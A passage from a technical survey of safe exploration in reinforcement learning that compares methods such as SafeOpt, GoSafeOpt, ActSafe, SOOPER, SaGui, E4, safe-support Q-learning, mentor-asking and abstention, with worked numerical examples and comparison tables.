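| 2 | 1.5 | It stops just short of the edge |
| 4 | 1.3 | It misses half of the safe settings above 1.0 |
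| 7 | 1.0 | It never leaves its starting point |

An assumed rate that is too low leads to violations, and one that is too high makes the expansion stall. At an assumed rate of 7, the drone needs a margin of 0.7 to take its first step but has only 0.6. Noise also makes the expansion stop early. If each measurement may be wrong by 0.05, the drone has to subtract 0.05 from every margin, and at an assumed rate of 2 it stops at 1.4 instead of 1.5.

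Now suppose that settings between 1.6 and 2.4 make the drone swing into the wall, but higher settings are safe again. The best setting is 3.0, with a return of 10, while 1.5 has a return of 6. The drone can't certify 3.0 from settings below 1.6, because any certificate that extended to 3.0 would also cover the unsafe settings in between. It therefore loses 40 per cent of the possible return, however long it trains.

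### SafeOpt and the best reachable policy

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt treats a whole policy as one point, like the drone's setting, and each experiment gives a noisy measurement of that policy's performance. In the original version, a policy is safe if its performance is above a threshold.

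SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for every point. The range is narrow near points the agent has tested and wide elsewhere. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It calculates the range of plausible performance for each policy.
2. It certifies a new policy if a certified one is close enough. The lower end of the certified policy's range, minus L times the distance between the two, must be at or above the threshold.
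3. Among the certified policies, it picks out those that might be the best and those that might help certify new ones.
4. It tests whichever of these has the widest range.

Some experiments therefore aim to widen the safe region rather than earn reward. An agent that tested only promising policies might never measure policies near the region's edge accurately enough to move beyond them.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tested policy is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds one within ε of the best reachable policy. A policy is reachable if the agent could certify it, step by step, if it knew the performance of each certified policy to within ε. The number of experiments grows with the number of reachable policies and roughly with 1/ε². The proof requires a safe starting policy, a known L, bounded noise and a known limit on how irregular the performance function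 can be.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to a small flying robot, starting from one set of controller parameters known to be safe. SafeOpt suits such problems because a simple controller has only a few parameters. It can't keep track of a safe region across the millions of parameters that a neural network may have.

### When the agent also has to get back

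SafeOpt treats each experiment as separate, but a robot's actions determine where it can go next. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) had already proposed defining safety for this case by whether the agent can return, which the robot in the ravine could not do. The paper proves that finding the best exploration policy among those that guarantee a return is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve large cases efficiently. Its method therefore searches a smaller set of policies that are all safe but may not include the best one.

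*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the requirement to return with SafeOpt's method of expansion. In its main example, a Mars rover explores terrain whose heights are unknown in advance, and trying to climb a slope steeper than 30° may damage it. The rover estimates unvisited slopes from nearby ones and only drives to a place if it can both get there and leave safely. If it checked only the slope ahead, it could end up somewhere with no safe way out.

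### Crossing an unsafe gap

Neither method can reach a separate safe region. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) is designed to reach one by testing policies that may be unsafe and stepping in before any harm occurs. The algorithm alternates between two stages.

The local stage works like SafeOpt, except that the agent also records every state it passes through during a safe experiment, together with the policy it was using. If the agent reaches one of these states again, that policy will keep it safe from there. One safe experiment therefore gives the agent a backup policy for many states.

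In the global stage, the agent tries a policy outside the certified region. At every measurement, it checks whether it is close enough to a recorded state for that state's backup policy to keep it safe. For example, suppose a backup policy has a margin of 0.6, the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between states, and the agent can move at most 0.1 between measurements. The agent may then continue if it is within 0.2 of the recorded state, because 2 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6. If no recorded state is close enough, the agent switches to the backup policy with the largest remaining margin. If it completes the experiment without switching, the new policy is safe, and local exploration can start from that policy.

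Sukhija and colleagues prove that all experiments are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm also finds the best safe policy to within ε, provided that this policy lies in a safe region the agent enters at some point. The agent can enter a region only if it can test a policy from that region without straying too far from its recorded states. In the drone example, a flight at 3.0 would have to stay close to states the drone had already visited at settings up to 1.6. Otherwise the backup policy would take over on every attempt.

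In a simulated task with a robot arm, SafeOpt barely improved on its initial policy over 200 experiments. GoSafeOpt found a second safe region, and its best policy came within 0.007 of the optimum found by an exhaustive search. Over 20 runs, 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's experiments were safe, compared with 100 per cent for SafeOpt. All of the failures occurred in the local stage.

EIC, a method that discourages unsafe experiments but permits them, was tested on a second simulated task. It performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe experiments, while GoSafeOpt had none. Violations brought no clear benefit here, because GoSafeOpt started with a safe policy and could cross the gaps between safe regions.

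Sukhija and colleagues also tuned a real robot arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. In three runs of 50 experiments each, the arm never broke its safety limit, and their algorithm found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did. For two of the three parameters, the algorithm chose values 20 per cent above the manufacturer's. However, 150 experiments without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 2 per cent, by the calculation in the section on safety from the first episode. The team also used a simulator and controlled experiments to choose the algorithm's settings, and they acknowledge that its assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

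The method works only for constraints on the worst moment of an episode, such as a limit on how close the agent gets to a wall. With a limit on total cost, a backup policy that would be safe on its own could still push the total over the limit, because the agent has already incurred some cost before switching to it.

### ActSafe: exploring where the model is uncertain

ActSafe extends the approach to limits on total cost and to policies with many parameters. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the state of the environment, instead of estimating the safety of each policy separately. It can then predict the cost of policies it has never tried.

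The model gives a best estimate and a margin of error for each state and action. Any environment that fits within all these margins is plausible. The agent starts with at least one safe policy and then proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates each policy's cost pessimistically, using the plausible environment in which that policy costs most.
2. It certifies policies that resemble an already certified one closely enough to stay within the cost limit.
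3. It runs the certified policy that it expects to pass through the most uncertain states and actions, whatever the reward.
4. It updates the model with the new data, which lowers the pessimistic estimates and lets it certify more policies.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops widening the region and looks for the certified policy with the highest return.

The theorem in *ActSafe* states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all episodes are safe and the final policy is within ε of the best one in the region the agent can reach. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly at a known rate, that its noise is normally distributed, and that the agent knows the reward and cost functions.

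This guarantee requires a very long exploration phase. If we ignore slowly changing factors, the number of episodes is proportional to T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the number of episodes by 64. The theorem also does not guarantee any level of reward during exploration, so the agent may earn very little in that phase.

Each expansion can be tiny. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both Lipschitz constants are 1. If a known policy has a pessimistic cost of 1 and the limit is 2, the theorem's rule certifies only policies whose actions differ from that policy's by less than about 0.001 at every step. The rule is this strict because a small change in one action could alter every later state. The practical version drops this rule and accepts any policy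 that stays within the limit in all plausible environments.

With Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration in simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart. A version that used the model's best estimate instead of a pessimistic one was unsafe. But ActSafe ended with a lower return on the pendulum task than the unsafe methods.

A second version of ActSafe uses neural networks and learns from camera images in Safety Gym. It begins with 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety doesn't count, because a network with random initial weights can't predict danger. These steps are less than 5 per cent of the training data and make up 200 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the robot spent 60 steps of each episode in hazards, roughly as the unconstrained SAC agent did in the earlier PointGoal tests, it would take 12,000 unsafe steps before safe learning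 began. After this phase, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the other methods, and its return was slightly below that of LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm that also learns a model.

### SOOPER: falling back on a known policy

ActSafe spends its first episodes gathering information regardless of reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, an algorithm that pursues reward from the start. SOOPER needs a baseline policy that is safe in every environment the agent initially considers plausible. The designer could train such a policy in a simulator or on existing data.

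At every step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the baseline policy. If the sum is below the cost limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the baseline policy.

For example, suppose the limit is 25 and we ignore discounting. The agent has incurred a cost of 10, and taking the proposed action and then following the baseline policy would add at most 12 on average. The total of 22 is within the limit, so the agent takes the action, which costs 1. Taking the next proposed action and then following the baseline would add 15 to the 11 incurred so far, for a total of 26. The agent therefore rejects that action and follows the baseline policy, which keeps the expected total cost for the episode to at most 22.

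This running total solves the problem that limits GoSafeOpt to constraints on the worst moment. It also lets the agent decide at each step whether to continue, whereas S-OPS picks a policy at random before the episode and must follow it to the end.

Between episodes, SOOPER improves its main policy in three stages:

1. It simulates episodes in its learned model, where the policy can do unsafe things without causing harm.
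2. If the safety rule would call on the baseline policy, the simulated episode ends there. The agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the baseline policy would have earned from that point.
3. The agent receives a bonus for visiting states and actions about which the model is uncertain.

In the second stage, the agent learns to avoid handing over to the baseline policy when it can safely earn more reward by itself. The bonus encourages it to collect data that will widen the safe region, but only as part of doing the task. As the model improves, the pessimistic cost estimates fall and the baseline policy takes over less often.

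Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode satisfies the limit on expected cost with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) × √N. Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about its environment and is larger for more complex environments. If Γ grows as fast as N^(1/7), the bound becomes linear in N and no longer guarantees that the agent approaches the best policy. Unlike the earlier bound for finite problems, which depends on the baseline margin, this one depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

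This guarantee compares the agent with the best feasible policy overall, unlike SafeOpt's. The agent can cross regions the baseline policy would never enter, as long as it can still return to that policy within its remaining budget. The theorem requires the best policy to be strictly feasible, and its assumptions about smoothness and noise are similar to ActSafe's.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained baseline policies in environments with slightly wrong physics, then continued training in environments with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks and performed at least as well as every competing method that also stayed within the limit. It was also safe in PointGoal1 when the baseline policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps, and in a cart-and-pole task with camera images.

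The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car chose an action 60 times a second, and delays in its motors and in the tracking system made control harder. Its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and afterwards it earned roughly twice the reward of its baseline policy. Wendl and colleagues repeated the test five times and report the average, which could hide a single run over the limit.

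### Where the expansion stops

Every method so far alternates between learning more about the environment and widening the safe region. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask where this process ends when the environment has no randomness and the agent must never enter an unsafe state.

In this account, an uncertain model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is safe and every possible next state is also in the zone, so the agent always has another safe action. A more accurate model has fewer possible next states and therefore allows a larger zone. A larger zone provides more data, which makes the model more accurate. The process stops at an equilibrium, where the zone is as large as the model allows and the model is as accurate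 as data from the zone can make it.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and that, with finitely many states and actions, the process ends after finitely many rounds. They also prove that the agent needs a bound such as L in addition to a safe starting point. To expand the zone, the agent has to rule out dangers outside it, but it can only collect data inside. This is impossible unless data from inside the zone gives information about what happens outside.

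The equilibrium may fall well short of the largest zone that is truly safe. Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated object that must stay within limits on its position and speed. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. They varied the assumed constant and the size of the area around the starting point in which the agent knows the true model:

| Assumed constant | Radius of the known area (states) | Share of the true safe zone found |
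|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 2 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 2 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 2 | 0.84% |
| 1.73 | 1 | 0.44% |
| 1.73 | 0 | 0.04% |

Overestimating the constant by 10 per cent did no harm, but overestimating it by 16 per cent made the agent lose almost the entire zone. The drop is probably so sudden because positions and speeds are whole numbers in this task, so the agent either rules out a possible next state or learns nothing. The drone with steps of 0.1 got stuck in the same way.

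No run violated the constraint, but none used a constant that was too low. The agent found 52 per cent of the safe zone in a pendulum task with the default settings, and 96 per cent in a simulated unicycle task. Part of the shortfall may come from the algorithm, which uses an approximation because the most accurate model is too hard to compute exactly.

Yang and colleagues advise starting with an assumed constant that is too high and lowering it until the agent finds a useful zone, but never below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop, because the steepest change in the agent's data can prove that an assumed constant is too low but not that it is high enough. A steeper change may lie outside the explored zone. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the true constant statistically from the steepest changes in recorded data, but this estimate can also be too low.

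### Staying safe while learning from human judgements

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents that learn from people's judgements, as language models do. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, receives no reward or cost values. Instead, people compare two responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether a single response is harmless enough.

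To find out which way to adjust the policy, the algorithm changes its parameters slightly in random directions and asks people to compare the results. This is what "zeroth-order" means. But people see the responses of these altered policies too, so the altered policies must also be safe. The algorithm starts from a policy that meets every harmlessness limit with room to spare and repeats these steps:

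1. It estimates the current policy's safety margin from the yes-or-no judgements and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. It tests slightly altered policies. The alterations are small enough to use up no more than half of a guaranteed minimum margin.
3. It combines the comparisons into an update that increases helpfulness, with a log barrier that pushes the policy away from the limits.
4. It shortens the update, if necessary, so that no margin falls by more than half.

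The second step uses the same rule as the drone. With a margin of 0.6 and a rate of 2, a change of up to 0.15 leaves a margin of at least 0.3.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training is safe and the final policy is close to the best one. Their proof assumes conditions that rule out the problem of unsafe gaps. Under these conditions, a policy is already nearly optimal if no small change would improve the barrier objective, so the algorithm can't get stuck in an inferior region.

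The guarantee requires on the order of ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ judgements, where d is the number of parameters. For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, that is about 330 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The experiments used fewer, but still far more than people could provide. Chen and colleagues adjusted eight parameters of a language model with 3 billion parameters, and two other models simulated the human judgements. A run of 300 updates with these settings takes about 157 million judgements. They compared ZO-LBPG with a method based on Lagrange multipliers:

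| Result with the language model | ZO-LBPG | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Updates with an unsafe policy | 0% | 43.5% |
| Smallest estimated safety margin | 0.025 | −0.51 |
| Helpfulness at the end (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The Lagrangian method gained 0.55 in helpfulness and ZO-LBPG gained 0.35. Some of that difference came from unsafe policies, but the Lagrangian method's safe policies still had an average helpfulness of 2.86. So after 300 updates, safe training had produced a worse policy. The theorem concerns much longer runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would eventually close. In a small artificial environment with 2,000 updates and ten runs per setting, ZO-LBPG again had no violations and a lower final reward than the Lagrangian method. About two thirds of the Lagrangian method's policies were unsafe.

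### What neural networks do to the guarantees

The theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER assume that the model is well calibrated, meaning that the true environment lies within the model's margins of error for every state and action. For a Gaussian process, this follows from the smoothness assumptions, but there is no such proof for neural networks.

In practice, both algorithms use the disagreement between several networks as the margin of error. As with BCPPO's critics, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction, and then even the most pessimistic one underestimates the danger. Designers can correct the margins by checking them against recorded data, but an agent that is widening its safe region depends most on predictions about places where it has no data.

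Yang and colleagues point out that the agent stays safe if the worst outcome its model predicts is at least as bad as what would really happen. This condition is weaker than perfect calibration, but just as hard to check in places the agent hasn't visited.

A designer could make the agent more pessimistic to allow for errors, but the theory requires extreme pessimism. SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to its cost estimates. Suppose the state has four dimensions, the discount factor is 0.99, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin of error is twice the model's uncertainty, and the constant that reflects the largest cost per step is 1. The theorem requires a penalty of 5,940 times the uncertainty at each step. Even an uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add 594 to the discounted cost, compared with the discounted limit of 2.5 in the SAC-Lag example. An agent with this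 penalty would almost always follow its baseline policy. With a smaller penalty it can explore, but the proof no longer applies.

The experiments suggest that imperfect estimates can still be useful. Wendl and colleagues found their networks' uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, and SOOPER stayed within its safety limits in simulation and on the race car. However, SOOPER had a baseline policy to fall back on. The image-based ActSafe needed unsafe data first, and then reduced violations without eliminating them. These results show that the algorithms worked in the environments tested, but they can't replace the missing proof for a new environment.

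ZO-LBPG depends less on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, because it measures each policy's safety directly from judgements of its responses. It still requires a bound on how fast a policy's safety can change when its parameters change. An engineer might be able to calculate one for the drone, but for a large neural network, a reliable bound may be so high that the agent can hardly move from its starting policy.

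## Where can the missing safety knowledge come from?

An agent that widens a known safe region must be given a safe policy to start from and, usually, a bound on how quickly safety can change. This knowledge can come from a laboratory, from an expert who can list the ways the environment might behave, from a controller that already avoids danger, or from a person who answers the agent's questions. In some tasks it is enough to know that doing nothing is safe.

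### A guide that learns where accidents do no harm

A designer can let an agent make its mistakes in a laboratory or a simulator, but may not yet know what task the agent will have to do. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, by Yang, Simão and colleagues, addresses this problem with a method called SaGui, short for "safe guide". SaGui first trains a policy, the guide, to move around within the cost limit. The guide then protects a second policy, the student, while the student learns the real task.

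The guide learns with SAC-Lag and may drive into hazards during training. It observes costs but no task reward. It earns a reward for the distance it covers at each step, so that it does not learn to stand still. Many students with different tasks can learn from the same guide.

The student has to learn in the real environment without breaking the limit. The guide helps it in two ways:

- Choosing actions: the student starts each episode, but after the first step that has a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
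- Steering the student's policy: the student earns a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to take. The weight of the bonus is the student's own Lagrange multiplier, so the student imitates the guide closely while its policy is unsafe and concentrates on the task once it is safe.

A theorem supports this transfer. Any policy that stays within the cost limit in the controlled setting also stays within the limit in the real one if three conditions hold. The robot must have the same actions in both settings, the real limit must be at least as high, and anything the guide can't observe, such as the goal's position, must not affect future costs. The policy then has the same expected cost in both settings.

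The theorem covers only the guide, not the combination of guide and student that acts in the real environment. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps and the student drives into the middle of a large hazard. The guide takes over after one unsafe step, but in a place it would not have entered on its own. Getting out may take more than the 24 steps that remain. With a limit of zero, the guide would always take over too late, because the student would already have exceeded the limit.

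The experiments used three Safety Gym tasks, ranging from a map with one fixed hazard to one with eight randomly placed hazards, with ten runs per method. Only SaGui and EGPO were safe throughout training, and EGPO had an expert policy that had already learned the real task. These results are averages, and *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported more cautiously that its method "almost completely" prevented violations.

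Without a guide, SAC-Lag and CPO exceeded the limit early in training, and in the hardest task they never became safe. Pre-training them in a task without the real reward did not solve this. A safe starting policy is therefore not enough if the agent can change it freely once it starts pursuing a new reward.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of SaGui to see what each contributed. When only the guide chose actions, training was safe but the student did not learn a safe, optimal policy. When only the student chose actions, it broke the safety limit early in training but ended with a safe policy. A version that gradually reduced the guide's share of control, regardless of the safety costs, was unsafe in the two harder tasks. The full method quickly reached returns similar to EGPO's, so training safely did not obviously reduce performance here.

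A guide that explores widely is more useful than one that is only safe. A guide that earned no reward for distance stayed safe but explored less of the environment, and its students needed more practice. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) proposes a more direct way to train a guide, called constrained entropy maximization. The guide is trained to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the environment, while a Lagrange multiplier enforces the cost limit. The algorithm measures this spread using the distance from each visited state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other visited states. Larger distances mean wider exploration. Yang and Spaan report that the resulting policies made learning on later tasks safer and faster.

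### When the simulator is wrong

SaGui's theorem no longer applies if costs or movements differ between the controlled setting and the real one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in that case the guide may provide no useful safety information. Yang notes in the dissertation that many real problems have no sufficiently accurate simulator.

Small simulator errors can add up over a long episode. Suppose that at each step, the real robot has a chance of at most e of ending up somewhere different from the simulated one. Their paths have separated after t steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, and from then on their costs can differ by up to 1 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected costs can differ by up to 368 if e is 1 in 1,000, and by up to about 5 if e is 1 in 100,000. A guide with an expected cost of 20 in the simulator is therefore only sure to meet a real limit of 25 if e is about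 1 in 100,000 or less.

Most errors do much less harm than this worst case. A designer can allow for some of them by training the guide under a stricter limit, though the guide may then explore less. But the designer can't find out how large the errors are by testing in the simulator.

### Planning for the worst possible model

An expert who can't build an accurate simulator may still be able to describe what could happen. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2022) uses this knowledge to protect an agent that learns in a single run without resets. The agent receives an uncertainty set, a collection of possible transition models that should include the true one.

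E4 treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to predict the results accurately. It then works as follows:

1. If the agent can find a nearly optimal policy that stays within the limit and uses only known states, it follows that policy.
2. Otherwise it heads for an unknown state. When it arrives, it repeatedly takes whichever action it has tried least in its current state.
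3. Before each of these experiments, it calculates what it would cost to return to the known states afterwards. It assumes the worst model in the uncertainty set and the maximum cost for every step in unknown states.
4. If another experiment might leave too little of the cost budget for the return, the agent goes back by the fastest route it can guarantee.
5. It then follows a low-cost policy in the known states for a while before it explores again.

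In a numerical example from the paper, each step costs at most 1, the discounted limit is 25, and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most three steps on average. The limit allows the agent 21 steps in unknown states on one trip. It can use at least 18 of these for experiments, leaving three for the return. It then follows the low-cost policy for 196 steps.

Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit throughout learning and the final policy is nearly as good as the best feasible one. However, the agent may need an impossible amount of data. For 100 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.99, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, an accepted error of 1 and a failure chance of 5 per cent, their formula requires nearly 10³² visits before a state counts as known. They suggest several ways to reduce this number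 but report no experiments.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent can get from any state to any other quickly, which rules out the ravine in the earlier example.
- It knows the maximum cost of a step.
- It has a low-cost policy that can keep it within the known states.
- The uncertainty set contains the true model, but is narrow enough for the agent to find a safe way back under every model in it.

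The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because data alone rule out almost nothing about states the agent has never visited. Bossens and Bishop illustrate the expert's role with a robot in a square room, where hitting a wall has a cost of 1. The expert does not know where all the walls are, but knows that opposite walls are at least five steps apart and that the robot's movements fail at most 10 per cent of the time. A robot that starts in one corner can therefore take a few steps along a wall before it has to plan for another wall ahead. If the walls were only three steps apart, the robot would hit one while its calculations showed no danger.

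Even with a correct set, E4 limits only the expected cost. Bossens and Bishop state that it is not designed for cases where a single path over the limit would be catastrophic.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

Many machines already have a controller that is safe but performs poorly. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses such a controller to learn a better policy without visiting unsafe states. The designer supplies a behaviour policy that stays within a set of safe states but varies its actions. This policy can be a hand-written controller with some randomness, or a neural network that imitates recorded safe runs.

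From this behaviour, the agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward after action a in state s. The final policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to

μ(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where μ is the behaviour policy and λ determines how closely the final policy must follow it. Apart from a small correction discussed below, an action that the behaviour policy never takes has a probability of zero, however good it might be.

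Suppose a controller takes a shortcut once in 1,000 times, and the shortcut is worth 1 more than its usual action. The final policy takes the shortcut 0.27 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and 96 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1. The agent can therefore perform much better than the controller by choosing the best of the controller's actions more often.

It can also make a rare risk routine. If the short cut is dangerous but caused no accident during training, the agent gets no signal to avoid it. Lim and colleagues call the assumption that the behaviour policy never leaves the safe set "primarily conceptual", and in practice they allow a small chance of visiting unsafe states. A network that imitates safe recordings may act unsafely, so they train from the recordings without letting the network control the system.

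The correction adds a little probability to every action because the calculation doesn't work with probabilities of zero. This causes no violations during training, since the behaviour policy still chooses the actions. But the agent never learns the value of an untried action, so in the version that stores values in a table, the estimate for that action stays at its starting value. In FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice, the starting value was zero, which did no harm because the only reward was for reaching the goal. In a task with negative rewards, zero could be the highest value in the table. If the tried actions have values of −5, λ is 1 and the correction gives an untried action a probability of 0.25 per cent, the formula makes the final policy take that action 27 per cent of the time.

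In the FrozenLake experiments, safe-support Q-learning and ordinary Q-learning both improved on the behaviour policy that supplied their data, but safe-support Q-learning learned faster. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, it also reached the best possible performance when choosing from a fixed list of actions, while most competing methods failed or were unstable.

The results were worse when the actions were continuous and the behaviour policy came from recorded data. The agent held the pole nearly upright but earned low returns. Some competing methods did better, and Lim and colleagues attribute this to those methods' ability to extrapolate beyond the data. An agent restricted to a controller's actions can't do this. If the controller always drives a delivery robot down the same corridor, the agent may learn to drive down it faster, but it won't discover that another corridor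 is shorter.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor can supply safety knowledge one situation at a time, when the agent needs it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent in an environment with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. At any step, the agent can ask the mentor to demonstrate what to do.

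The agent first predicts the mentor's action from the mentor's earlier answers. It then searches those answers for the most similar state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.

Using a mentor's answer from one state in another is safe only if similar states call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues assume that doing so increases the chance of a catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. A doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure how similar two states are. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

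Under these assumptions, the regret (the reward lost compared with the mentor) and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds grow like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For a million steps, this gives about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 100,000 with two and 534,000 with ten. An agent with many sensors may therefore need help on more than half of its steps for a very long time.

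The guarantee holds even if the mentor is imperfect, but then the agent only learns to do about as well as that mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can do better if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That proof requires a finite number of states and a finite list of possible environments.

A mentor who makes dangerous mistakes passes them on to the agent. With a poor measure of similarity, the agent may not ask for help when it should. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which may be impossible in a car that has begun to skid.

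### Abstaining when the situation is unfamiliar

If no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that already has a policy for its task. In each round, the agent sees a new situation and either runs this policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while running the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. There is no separate cost function, so very large negative rewards represent irreparable harm.

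The method assumes a policy known to earn a positive reward in one familiar situation, and a known limit L on how much the reward changes per unit of distance from that situation. Unlike S-OPS, it does not need a policy with a known safety margin.

One theorem shows that the agent must be cautious, because an algorithm that always runs the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. A second theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works.

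The algorithm therefore learns only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and always abstains beyond it. It divides this region into small cells and runs the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there, then abstains in that cell from then on. The agent still incurs losses while learning, but the region limits their size. Over a million rounds with L = 1, the region has a radius of about 14, so a single trial can lose about 14 on average.

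Liaw and Plaut prove that regret grows sublinearly if the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but the bound is weak in practice. In one dimension, with L = 1 and a million rounds, its first term is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants, while an agent that always abstains loses at most 1 million. In higher dimensions, the bound is even closer to linear.

A second term in the bound covers the reward the agent gives up by abstaining in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a situation has a 1/r chance of being more than a distance r from the familiar one. The agent then abstains without learning in about 72,000 of a million rounds, even if its policy would have worked well in all of them.

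The method requires that abstaining be safe in every situation. A medical program can leave a decision to a doctor, but many machines have no such option. The agent must also know L, and as with SafeOpt, setting L too low can lead to harm.

### The risk moves to whoever produced the knowledge

None of these sources removes the need to find out what is dangerous. SaGui's guide breaks the safety limit in the laboratory, and Yang and colleagues don't include those violations in their results. E4 relies on an expert who has learned how the environment can behave. Safe-support Q-learning needs a controller that somebody developed or safe runs that somebody recorded. A mentor may have learned from past accidents, and an agent that abstains relies on someone having established that doing nothing is safe.

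Moving the risk can still be worthwhile, because a crash in a padded laboratory does less harm than one in the street, and many robots can share the same knowledge. If a guide takes 100,000 unsafe steps in training and then serves 1,000 robots, that averages 100 unsafe steps per robot. But an error in the shared knowledge can make all 1,000 robots unsafe in the same way.

| Source of knowledge | What somebody must supply | Guarantee | Cost to the final policy | How it fails |
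|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled setting (SaGui) | A place to practise with the same costs and safety-related movements | The guide keeps to the expected-cost limit in the real task; for guide and student together, the evidence is experimental | No obvious loss in three tasks | The real environment differs, or the student leaves the guide too little budget |
| Set of possible models (E4) | A narrow set that contains the true model, the maximum step cost and a low-cost policy for known states | Expected cost stays within the limit throughout learning, with high probability | Almost none in theory, after an impractical amount of data | The set omits the true model, or is too wide to allow exploration |
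| Safe behaviour policy (safe-support Q-learning) | A varied policy or recorded runs that stay in safe states | No unsafe states in training, if the behaviour policy never reaches one | Misses good actions outside the behaviour policy | A rare risk in the data becomes routine |
| Mentor | Timely answers and a reliable measure of similarity | Sublinear regret against the mentor and a falling rate of questions | About as good as the mentor | The mentor is wrong or too slow, or different situations look alike |
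| Option to abstain | A safe way to do nothing, a policy that works in one familiar situation, and L | Sublinear regret for a fixed distribution of situations | Gives up reward in unfamiliar situations | Doing nothing is unsafe, or L is too low |
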